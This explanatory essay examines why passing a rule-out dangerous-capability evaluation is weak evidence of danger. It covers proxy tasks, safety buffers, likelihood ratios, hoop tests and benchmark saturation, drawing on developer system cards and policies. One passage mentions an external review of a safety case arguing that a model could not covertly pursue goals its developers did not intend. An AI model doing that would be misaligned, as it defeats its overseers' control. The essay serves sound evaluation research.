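# Why passing a rule-out capability evaluation says little about how dangerous an AI model is

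## What is a rule-out evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something, or help a person do something, that could cause severe harm. The usual worries are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI that takes over the work of AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests to help decide what safeguards a model needs. A capability threshold is the level of real-world dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters on its answers. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological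 or nuclear weapons.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of how developers could argue that their systems are safe, points out that it would be dangerous to test directly whether an AI system can develop a bioweapon. Developers instead use proxy tasks, which are easier, safer or cheaper than the dangerous task they stand in for. Some proxies are very different from what they represent. The paper suggests a score above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development as a proxy for a terrorist getting a complete set of weapon instructions from a chatbot. It suggests opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, as a proxy for an AI system surviving and supporting itself financially on the internet. Most evaluations use stand-ins like these. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes them as much easier than anything a catastrophe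 would require, which is why they can reassure now but may stop doing so as models improve.

A good proxy still needs a reasoned link to the harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the decision that the result will inform, then asks who might do the harm and which ability would make the critical difference to them. In its running example, an official wants to know whether an AI system would let software developers with no security training attack the critical infrastructure they work for. Gekker and colleagues exclude general programming, because these developers can already program, and keep the ability to move between machines inside a network. They set the threshold at code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. The 10% is a working assumption, but every test needs a threshold like it, and they want experts to choose it at the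 design stage, before there are any results.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, sorts its evaluations into two kinds (section 8.1). A rule-out evaluation aims to establish that a model is below a particular capability threshold. If the model misses the performance target, Anthropic concludes with confidence that the model does not yet have the capability of concern at that level. A rule-in evaluation aims to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it sets a higher bar and requires consistent, reliable performance. Most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-outs.

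The target score on a rule-out evaluation is called its rule-out threshold, which is easy to confuse with the capability threshold. Anthropic warns that crossing a rule-out threshold "does not automatically imply a rule-in". It means only that the evaluation is no longer useful for ruling the capability out. Even a high score on a rule-in evaluation is not enough to rule the capability in, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the safety policy) decide based on all the evidence.

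A model passes a rule-out evaluation when it scores at or above the rule-out threshold, and fails when it scores below. If the test counts mistakes, fewer mistakes mean a higher score. A pass is the unwelcome result because it removes the reassurance that a fail would give. The literature does not use "pass" consistently. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) describes models that "just barely pass the test" for a higher level of danger. It also requires dangerous models to pass "red-teaming", in which experts try to draw harmful help out of them, and there a pass is the safe outcome.

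When models score so high that a test no longer separates them or supports a rule-out, the test has reached saturation.

### A test with three zones

Two of the virology tests in the Opus 4.6 card have both rule-out and rule-in score thresholds. They are long, multi-step tests in which the model uses tools, and they relate to the weapons threshold described above. A model that crosses that weapons threshold requires the safeguards Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. A score below 50% rules the capability out, and a score above 80% counts as a rule-in. Anthropic requires additional evaluation for scores in between.

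Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on one test and 0.90 on the other, counting its best of five attempts on each. Both scores are passes, so neither test can help show that the model is below the threshold. The 0.90 is also evidence that the model has the capability. The 0.79 falls just inside the middle zone, although Anthropic describes it as "at" the rule-in threshold, and on its own it doesn't settle whether the model has the capability.

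Opus 4.6's score of 0.79 is even more surprising because two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 (0.845) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.89), scored above the 80% threshold on the same test. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had become safe, because scores fluctuate and falling one percentage point below a threshold that someone chose is very weak evidence. No decision depended on the result, since Anthropic ran its ASL-3 tests mostly for comparison with previous models and released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards.

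For a model in the middle zone, the additional evidence could come from expert red-teaming or from an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. Many tests have no upper threshold. Anthropic writes that it expects models that do poorly on one set of biology questions, made by SecureBio, to be unable to help with creative bioweapons development. But it also writes that it is unclear where a "passing score" should go, so it had no agreed way to interpret a high score.

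### Why the line sits below the danger

Developers deliberately set rule-out thresholds below the level of concern because a model's abilities grow during training and testing takes time. A developer who waited for a test to show real danger might find that the model had passed the level of concern since the previous test.

Anthropic's 2023 policy measures progress in effective compute, roughly the amount of computing it would have taken to reach the same ability without improvements in training technique. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning. It aimed for a safety buffer in which its tests would trigger a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern.

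Suppose the test triggers at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. A model just under 1 at one test can grow to just under 4 before the next. It will then pass with only about two thirds of the effective compute at which the danger begins. So if the scheme works as intended, the first model to pass has not reached the capability threshold. The policy's instructions fit this reading. If a model passes before the stronger safeguards are ready, the company must pause training and find out whether the test was too conservative or the model really is close to the next level. If the test was too conservative, staff write new tests.

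*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the same method. It explains that evaluations cannot run constantly, so developers currently choose a buffer, in effective compute or months, and then a "pass condition" on a set of evaluations that would indicate the model is that far from the full capability threshold. It also concedes that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract. This makes buffers hard to set, because a developer has to know roughly where the danger starts to place a test a factor of six below it. Anthropic's factor of six was a target, and nobody had measured the actual distance.

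A generous buffer can also make an evaluation too strict. Gekker and colleagues warn that this can lead to needless limits on a model and can undermine the test's credibility before a real risk appears.

### The inability argument

A low score on proxy tasks is reassuring only as part of a longer argument. Clymer and colleagues call it an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if it ran on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power.

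The argument starts with a red team (people who think like attackers), which lists the strategies that users or the system itself could use to cause a catastrophe. The red team then devises proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that cannot do them cannot carry out those strategies either. Next, the developer shows that the system fails at the tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on demonstrations by people who can do them). For this to show that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, the fine-tuning must reliably bring out what the system can do, the system must not acquire the ability while in use, and the red team must be roughly as good at finding strategies as real adversaries would be.

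A rule-out is a claim about what a model can do at its best, so it depends on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and fine-tuning to draw out the model's best performance. When testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model tools, refined its prompts after studying failures, tested versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score that any version reached on its automated weapons tests. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's policy.

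A rule-out evaluation supports a conclusion only when the model fails, because the red team only has to find tasks where failure implies that the harm is out of reach. Success on those tasks doesn't have to imply that the harm is within reach, and if the tasks are a set of exam questions, it can fall far short of showing that.

Developers have relied on this kind of argument because it is practical. Clymer and colleagues rate capability evaluations as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can provide, but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities in question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability arguments, which will no longer work once systems cross the thresholds.

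### The same idea at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic names its tests after the conclusion they can support, while OpenAI's names have more to do with the effort involved. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that under the framework's second version (April 2025), OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" often and expert-led "deep dives" less often. If scalable evaluations indicate that a model may have reached or be close to Critical, the highest capability threshold, an internal safety group can ask for a deep dive, according to the framework text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A high score on a scalable evaluation can therefore prompt further investigation, much as a pass does at Anthropic, though an outsider couldn't tell this from the name.

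OpenAI's public statements distinguish between being unable to rule out a capability and finding that a model has it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made clear that this assessment was preliminary and that Astra had not yet been classified as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave it that classification on 1 September, after further evaluations. For those 25 days, OpenAI was in the position a developer is in after a model passes a rule-out evaluation, with no assurance that the capability was absent and no finding that it was present. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL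 Training* reported that August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind's researchers use the single term "dangerous capability evaluation" for a test of whether a system is approaching a threshold or has exceeded it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they prefer measuring gradual progress through milestones within a task to recording a binary pass or fail. Milestones give more information about how far a model has progressed, but they don't by themselves show at what point on the scale it becomes dangerous.

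Anthropic may not keep using this vocabulary. It released the Opus 4.6 card under an earlier policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since April, bases its recommendations for the industry on strong arguments for safety instead of AI Safety Levels. In it, Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

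### An early plain statement

Luca Righetti's August 2024 essay, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, described the problem in ordinary language well before the Opus 4.6 card. Righetti asks the reader to imagine running an AI company and wondering whether its latest model could teach a layperson to make a bioweapon. The model does as well on a hard biology test as doctoral students who have an hour per question and internet access. But recalling facts is a small part of laboratory work, so the company tests whether the model can work out why an experiment went wrong. Even if a later model can do this, a layperson might not know what to ask, or might lack the manual skill to act on the answer. The company could then test whether the model can coach beginners in a real laboratory, but some experts would still have credible objections to a good result.

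A model that does badly on a rule-out evaluation is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Righetti calls this "one-directionality". When a model passes, developers make a harder test, which provides reassurance until a model passes that one too. Righetti worries that a dangerous model could pass every existing test and decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Righetti wanted agreement in advance on tests hard enough that passing them would justify action.

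Clymer and colleagues had sounded more confident five months earlier. They wrote that developers can "easily" provide evidence that a system has a dangerous capability by showing that it performs an array of proxy tasks. Passing those tasks is evidence, but its strength depends on how many times more likely a dangerous model is to pass than a harmless one. When the proxies are as remote from the dangerous capability as an exam or a Mechanical Turk account, a harmless system could produce much of the same evidence.

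## Why does a low score count for more than a high one?

Causing a catastrophe takes several abilities, and a rule-out evaluation usually tests only some of them. One of the abilities in Righetti's essay is working out why an experiment went wrong. This is necessary for coaching a beginner through making a virus, but it doesn't guarantee success, because the beginner still has to do the work.

The inference therefore works in only one direction. If every model that can coach a beginner passes the troubleshooting test, then a model that fails the test can't coach a beginner, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Concluding that it can is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, anyone who can run a marathon can run a mile, so a person who can't run a mile can't run a marathon, but plenty of people who can run a mile couldn't finish a marathon.

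Anthropic avoids the mistake in the Opus 4.6 card. The model had largely saturated the automated tests for a more severe weapons threshold, which concerns substantial help to state programmes, but Anthropic wrote that this was "not indicative of harm".

### From logic to probability

The logical argument is too simple, because a dangerous model could fail a test. The testers may have prompted it badly, or the task may be less necessary for causing harm than they thought. The argument also leaves out how often harmless models pass, which determines how much evidence of danger a pass provides.

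Sensitivity is the probability that a model with the dangerous capability passes the test. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a model without the capability passes. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.) Together they give the likelihood ratio of each result, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not:

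- likelihood ratio of a pass = sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate
- likelihood ratio of a fail = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

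- odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous capability. The test has a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 0.04, so the odds drop from 1:9 to 1:225, a probability of about 0.4%. If the model passes, the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.5, or 1.96, and the probability rises to about 18%.

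The same calculation can be done with 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. On this test, 98 of the dangerous models and 450 of the 900 harmless ones pass, so only 98 of the 548 models that pass are dangerous, compared with 2 of the 452 that fail.

A fail cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to one twenty-fifth, while a pass doesn't quite double them. In percentage points the two changes look almost equal, since a fail lowers the probability by 9.6 points and a pass raises it by 7.9. The developer can be nearly sure after a fail that the capability is absent, but a model that passes is still more than four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

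The 98% and 50% are illustrative, and real values would be hard to defend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of weighing on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. For each claim, they considered whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They used verbal grades such as "moderate confirmation" instead of numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who did the exercise found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but they could not use the results directly.

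### When would a pass be strong evidence?

A pass is strong evidence of danger only if harmless models rarely pass. The table varies only the false-alarm rate, keeping the 10% starting probability and the 98% sensitivity.

| False-alarm rate | A pass multiplies the odds by | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 11% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 18% | 0.4% |
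| 10% | 9.8 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 98 | 92% | 0.2% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 50% to 1% turns a pass from weak evidence of danger into strong evidence, but it hardly changes what a fail means, which depends much more on sensitivity. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, lowering sensitivity from 98% to 80% raises the chance of danger after a fail roughly tenfold, to 4.3%. This is a real concern because *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

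As a rough guide in medical research, a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for ruling a diagnosis in, and one below 0.1 is strong evidence for ruling it out, according to *The accuracy of diagnostic ultrasound imaging for musculoskeletal soft tissue pathology*. By that standard, the fail in the worked example is strong evidence, but the pass falls far short. With a sensitivity of 98%, a pass would reach a ratio of 10 only if fewer than one in ten harmless models passed.

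A fail moves the odds further than a pass exactly when the false-alarm rate is higher than the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous models that fail. This assumes that dangerous models pass more often than harmless ones. In the worked example, the false-alarm rate is 50% and the miss rate is 2%. If both were 2%, a pass would multiply the odds by 49 and a fail would divide them by 49.

High sensitivity is not enough by itself, even for a rule-out. If 98% of dangerous models and 98% of harmless models score high, neither a high score nor a low one changes the odds that a model is dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the security company APIsec's research lab, makes this point about attempts to draw harmful output from a model. If an attack works on an unsafe model 90% of the time and on a safe model 10% of the time, one failed attack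 divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the attack works on a safe model 85% of the time, one failure divides those odds by only 1.5. A developer who reports only the 90% success rate leaves out the figure readers need to tell these cases apart.

Kaur also shows that the imbalance can reverse when testers are counting rare harmful answers. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A tester who sends 520 prompts and gets no harmful answers has learned little, because the unsafe model would produce that result 59% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 0.77. One harmful answer is slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.54. If the unsafe model's rate is instead one in 100 and the acceptable model's is half that, getting no harmful answers is the stronger evidence. A low score should count for more than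 a high one only when a dangerous model would have been very likely to score high.

Developers could test how well a proxy task predicts performance on other tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers check a proxy against similar tasks before applying its results to dissimilar ones. Its example of a minimum standard is an R² above 0.25, which means the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other tasks. A proxy could meet that standard and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

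### Why accept so many false alarms?

A test that only half of all harmless models pass makes sense if missing a dangerous model is far worse than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to more testing or to safeguards that the model didn't need, but a miss could mean releasing a model that helps someone make a weapon.

Suppose the developer raises the rule-out threshold so that only 10% of harmless models pass, but sensitivity falls to 80%. Among the same 1,000 models, this gives 360 fewer false alarms but misses 18 more dangerous models. The change is worth making only if a miss is less than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer worried about pandemics would surely consider a miss worse than that.

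Easy proxies are also cheap and quick to run. Anthropic ran its automated weapons tests on several versions of Opus 4.6, including the final one. Red-teaming and uplift trials take longer, so it ran those on a version from earlier in training.

With an easy task, the developer can also be more confident that a dangerous model could do it. But more of the harmless models can do it too, so making a task easier tends to raise both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

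Too many false alarms can still undermine a test's credibility, a risk that *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls "crying wolf". If staff find that passes are nearly always harmless, they may stop investigating them properly, and then the test's high sensitivity is no use.

### Hoop tests

Political scientists and historians developed a similar logic in process tracing, a method that tests an explanation of a single event against particular pieces of evidence. Mahoney's *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (2012) takes the terms "hoop test" and "smoking-gun test" from Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a hypothesis is true, so failing eliminates the hypothesis but passing doesn't confirm it. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that could exist only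 if the hypothesis is true, so passing confirms it but failing doesn't eliminate it. A rule-out evaluation is meant to work like a hoop test, and a rule-in evaluation like a smoking-gun test.

One of Mahoney's examples is Theda Skocpol's claim that peasant communities were strong in eighteenth-century France but not in nineteenth-century Prussia. Strong communities needed some land of their own and some freedom from landlords and officials. Prussian peasants east of the Elbe had tiny plots at most, and landlords supervised them closely, so we can reject the hypothesis that their communities were strong. French peasants had both land and freedom, which is consistent with strong communities but doesn't prove that they existed.

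Mahoney adds that the rarer the required evidence is, the more passing a hoop test supports a hypothesis, because rare evidence is hard to explain unless the hypothesis is true. If the evidence is always present, every hypothesis passes and the test is trivial. Mahoney illustrates this with Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's work on the Indian state of Kerala. If women in Kerala had high status, female literacy and life expectancy should be fairly high, and they were. Because that was unusual for a poor state, Mahoney treats it as considerable support for the hypothesis. In AI testing terms, the test was hard to pass because its false-alarm rate was low.

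The comparison is limited because the necessary conditions come from different sources. Skocpol could argue that a strong peasant community has land and autonomy almost by definition. A red team that picks proxy tasks is predicting which abilities an attacker will need, and it could overlook a route that avoids them. Mahoney allows for this sort of doubt. When the underlying generalisation is only probable, a hoop test becomes what process tracers call a straw in the wind, which favours one side without settling the matter. The facts about eighteenth-century French peasants also won't change before the next study, whereas the next AI model will probably be better at the task.

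### A blood test for clots

The medical test most like the worked example is the D-dimer test, which doctors use on patients who may have a blood clot in the legs or lungs. D-dimer is a fragment that the body produces when it breaks down a clot. Nearly everyone with a clot has a high level of it, but so do many people with cancer, infections or recent surgery.

Der Sahakian, Claessens and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of D-Dimers to Rule Out Venous Thromboembolism Events across Age Categories*, studied 1,004 emergency patients in Paris whose risk of a clot was low or intermediate. Overall, 7% had one. The D-dimer test had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 57%, so its false-alarm rate was 43%. Three of the 539 patients who tested negative had a clot (0.6%), as did 67 of the 465 who tested positive (14%). A positive result roughly doubled the probability of a clot but still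 left it unlikely, much as a pass does in the worked example.

Doctors therefore stop investigating after a negative result if the patient is at low or intermediate risk, but usually order a CT scan after a positive one, as Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal (2024) explain in *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*. They add that doctors don't use the test on patients who already seem very likely to have a clot in the lungs, because even a negative result might not be reassuring enough. Similarly, if the AI developer in the worked example had started with a 50% chance of danger instead of 10%, a fail would have left a 3.8% chance, which may be far too high when the danger is a pandemic.

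A positive result can become almost uninformative when a test is used on a different population. *Using Quantitative D-Dimer to Determine the Need for Pulmonary CT Angiography* reports results for 426 COVID-19 patients, of whom 18.5% had a clot in the lungs. At the usual cut-off, the D-dimer test was positive for every patient with a clot, but also for 92.5% of those without one. A positive result therefore raised the probability of a clot from 18.5% to just under 20%.

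Age has a similar effect. In the Paris study, the false-alarm rate was 16.5% for patients under 30 and about 93% for those over 90. Individual patients become more likely to test positive as they age, but a hospital keeps seeing new young patients. AI developers keep testing more capable models, which are more likely to pass whether or not they are dangerous.

Medicine also has a way to correct for the drift. Researchers proposed a higher cut-off for patients over 50, which rises with age, and then checked whether it was safe. Righini and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors sent patients home without treatment for a clot if they were above the old cut-off but below the new one. Of 331 such patients, one had a confirmed clot in the next three months. Scans and follow-up show doctors which patients had a clot, so they can also discover when the test's sensitivity is lower than expected.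 *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* reports a sensitivity of 87.4% in one group of 1,316 emergency patients, well below the usual figure of more than 95%. AI developers who move a rule-out threshold have no equivalent of the scan, because they can't safely let people try to build weapons with each model and count how many succeed.

### A pass is still some evidence

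A pass is still evidence of danger if dangerous models pass more often than harmless ones. In the worked example, a pass raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 18%, and a developer would be wrong to ignore that. Anthropic's phrase "not indicative of harm" is strictly true only if harmless models pass just as often as dangerous ones. That may be nearly the case for a saturated test, but anyone claiming so would have to argue for it.

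The change from a fail to a pass is also easy to overinterpret. With the same 10% starting point, the odds of danger are 49 times higher after a pass than after a fail. A factor of 25 comes from losing the reassurance that a fail would have given, which only returns the developer to its estimate before the test. The remaining factor of 1.96 is the only evidence that the model is dangerous.

Passing several tests could be stronger evidence than passing one. If five tests had the same error rates and were independent, passing all of them would raise the probability from 10% to 76%. Real tests are not independent, because a model that is good at biology in general will do well on most biology tests, whether or not it could help anyone make a weapon. At the extreme, if every model that passes one test passes all five, the last four passes add no information and the probability stays at 18%.

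Whether 18% is enough to act on depends on the consequences and on who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two positions on that burden. Righetti, who worries about weak evidence, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. On their view, a developer whose model passes a rule-out evaluation needs new evidence of safety before going ahead, even if the model is probably harmless.

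## What does a pass say about how far past the threshold a model is?

The worked example in the previous section treated models as either dangerous or harmless. Real models vary in how dangerous they are, and a developer whose model has passed a rule-out evaluation wants to know how far beyond the rule-out threshold it is. Anthropic had this problem when it tested Opus 4.6 against the capability threshold for fully automating the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had passed most of the automated tests, and Anthropic wrote that "the margin to the threshold is unclear".

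Suppose a single number measures a model's dangerous ability. The rule-out threshold is 0 and danger begins at 1.5, because developers set rule-out thresholds below the level of concern. The test makes no errors, so a model passes exactly when its ability is at or above 0. Before the test, the developer has a rough estimate of the model's ability (a prior) in the form of a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its mean is the developer's best guess, and its spread (the standard deviation) is larger when the developer is less certain.

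A pass rules out every value below 0 and does nothing else. The developer cuts off that part of the curve and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 100% again. Scaling up keeps the proportions the same, so if a capability of 1 was twice as likely as a capability of 2 before the test, it still is afterwards. Since every dangerous model passes this test, the calculation is a single division:

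- probability of danger after a pass = probability of danger before it ÷ probability of passing

The table gives the result for three priors. The last column is the median, which the model's capability is equally likely to be above or below.

| Prior | Chance of passing | Probability of danger before the test | Probability of danger after a pass | Median capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
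| Mean 0, spread 1 | 50% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 0.67 |
| Mean 0, spread 2 | 50% | 22.7% | 45.3% | 1.35 |
| Mean 2, spread 1 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 70.8% | 2.03 |

The first two rows could describe two developers with the same best guess about the same model, one less certain than the other. After the model passes, the first puts the probability of danger at 13% and the second at 45%. Both have read the test correctly, but they disagree about how likely it is that a model is far above 0, which the test doesn't measure. Both thought a pass was 50% likely, so the result gives no reason to prefer one prior to the other.

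The answer also depends on where the danger begins. The first developer's 13% would rise to 32% if the danger began at 1 instead of 1.5, and fall to about 5% if it began at 2. A developer can't work out the distance between the test and the danger from a pass.

The third row describes a later model, which the developer already expects to have a capability of about 2. The developer therefore already thought the model was probably dangerous, and a pass raises that probability by less than two percentage points. A fail would have cut it to zero, but there was only a 1 in 44 chance of a fail. The same test has a false-alarm rate of 46% in the first row and 93% in the third. The D-dimer test's false-alarm rate rises with patients' age in much the same way.

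Random error in the test makes little difference. If each score includes an error with a spread of 0.5, half of the models in the first row still pass, and so do nearly all of those above 1.5. The probability of danger after a pass is still 13.4%.

Treating capability as one number is a bigger simplification. A model could be far past the danger level at recalling facts but well below it at planning an experiment. The danger may not begin at a definite point either. Anthropic writes that there is no "bright line" at which the abilities covered by its autonomy thresholds become concerning. Both problems make it even harder to tell from a pass how close a model is to being dangerous.

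### How much information is in an expected result?

Information theory gives another way to see why the later model's pass is worth so little. The entropy of a test is the average surprise in its result, measured in bits. If *p* is the chance of passing:

- entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

If a model has a 50% chance of passing a test, the result has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. At a 98% chance, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, and most of that comes from the unlikely fail, because a fail would carry 5.6 bits of surprise and a pass only 0.03.

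A developer can gain a full bit of information and still learn little about how dangerous the model is. In the first row of the table, the developer finds out for certain whether the model is above or below 0, but the uncertainty about whether it is above 1.5 falls on average by only 0.07 bits, from 0.35 to 0.28.

The information from individual test questions shrinks in a similar way. Item response theory is a statistical method, originally for human exams, that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a version with two numbers for each question. The difficulty, *b*, is the level of ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply that chance rises around that level. For a model of ability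 *θ*, the chance of a correct answer, *P*, and the information in the answer are:

- *P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))
- information = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

Information here means how precisely an answer helps to locate the model's ability. It is greatest when *P* is 50%. If *a* is 1, the information is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and 0.02 when *P* is 98%, so a tester would need about 13 questions that the model gets right 98% of the time to learn as much as from one that it gets right half the time.

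Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the method to eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and up to 192 language models. These benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, not dangerous abilities, but the mathematics is the same. On several of them, about ten questions matched to a model's estimated ability were enough to recover its score on the full benchmark. This cut the cost of testing by 97–99%, which suggests that most of the questions add little information about any one model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also finds that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

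*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the calculated information collapses for a large share of benchmark questions. The collapse is worst at the extremes of ability, so it affects comparisons between the strongest models, which matter most here. But part of it comes from treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact, and averaging over the range of plausible difficulties largely avoids the problem. An easy question can therefore still provide a little information if its difficulty is uncertain.

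### Crossing the threshold and reaching the top score

Saturation can mean that a test no longer gives reassurance, because a model has crossed the rule-out threshold, or that it no longer ranks models, because several are close to the maximum score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that a benchmark loses both its ability to distinguish models and its usefulness in safety cases when several models approach perfect scores. But if the rule-out threshold is well below the maximum, the test stops giving reassurance before it stops ranking models.

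One of Anthropic's test suites asks a model to carry out self-contained AI research tasks and has a rule-out threshold of 0.6. Anthropic reports scores of 0.604 for Opus 4.5 and 0.6124 for Opus 4.6. Both models passed, but a better model could still score much higher.

The gap is wider on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Anthropic considers its threshold reached when a model matches the experts' average of 22.1%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7%, Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that made the test, reports 52.0% for a pre-release version of another model, the highest score it had recorded. The test could still distinguish between some models that scored well above the threshold, which is unusual. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*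 found that on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of this kind, models went from mostly below the human experts in early 2023 to nearly perfect scores.

A test can also stop being able to rank models when no rule-out threshold is involved. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of attempts, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts at each challenge, it solved every one Anthropic ran. Anthropic calls the test saturated because there is almost no room left for improvement. But the company's policy set no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so there was none to rule out.

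Anthropic uses the same word for a suite of AI research tasks that models could still improve on. One task is to speed up the training of a small language model. The threshold is a fourfold speed-up, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speed-up. A speed-up has no fixed maximum, so Anthropic could probably have kept using the task to rank models. It planned to discontinue the suite anyway, because the suite was no longer useful for ruling out the capability.

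A score of 0.61 on the suite with the 0.6 threshold is presumably less worrying than a score of 0.95, though both pass. Anthropic calls the line between weak and strong performance on that suite subjective, and says that scores above the line would require closer scrutiny.

Researchers may still be able to partly rank models by capability after they reach the top score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether the way a model solves easy questions predicts how well it will do on hard ones. The researchers used only correct solutions, so that differences in score could not reveal which models were more capable, and compared several ways of analysing the transcripts (full records of each model's work). The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts. Across 16 models, this reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with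 assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat that simple assumption in four of the ten periods the researchers examined. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. A safety test that underestimates a new kind of model is unreliable when developers need it most. Hiding the model's reasoning also increased the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science, and outsiders often can't see the reasoning of commercial models.

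Even if the method were reliable, it would only make it possible to rank models again. The experiment predicted scores on harder benchmark questions, and a developer would still need to know which scores indicate that a model is dangerous.

### A score with no agreed meaning

The creative-biology test shows how hard it is to know how far past the threshold a model is. Its questions, written by SecureBio, ask about the unusual biological knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms creatively, and Anthropic had no agreed passing score for them. Anthropic thinks they may be weak proxies for developing novel bioweapons. Because the organisms are harmless, the questions contain little that would help someone build such a weapon. People with doctorates in biology scored 14%, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.8%, Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%.

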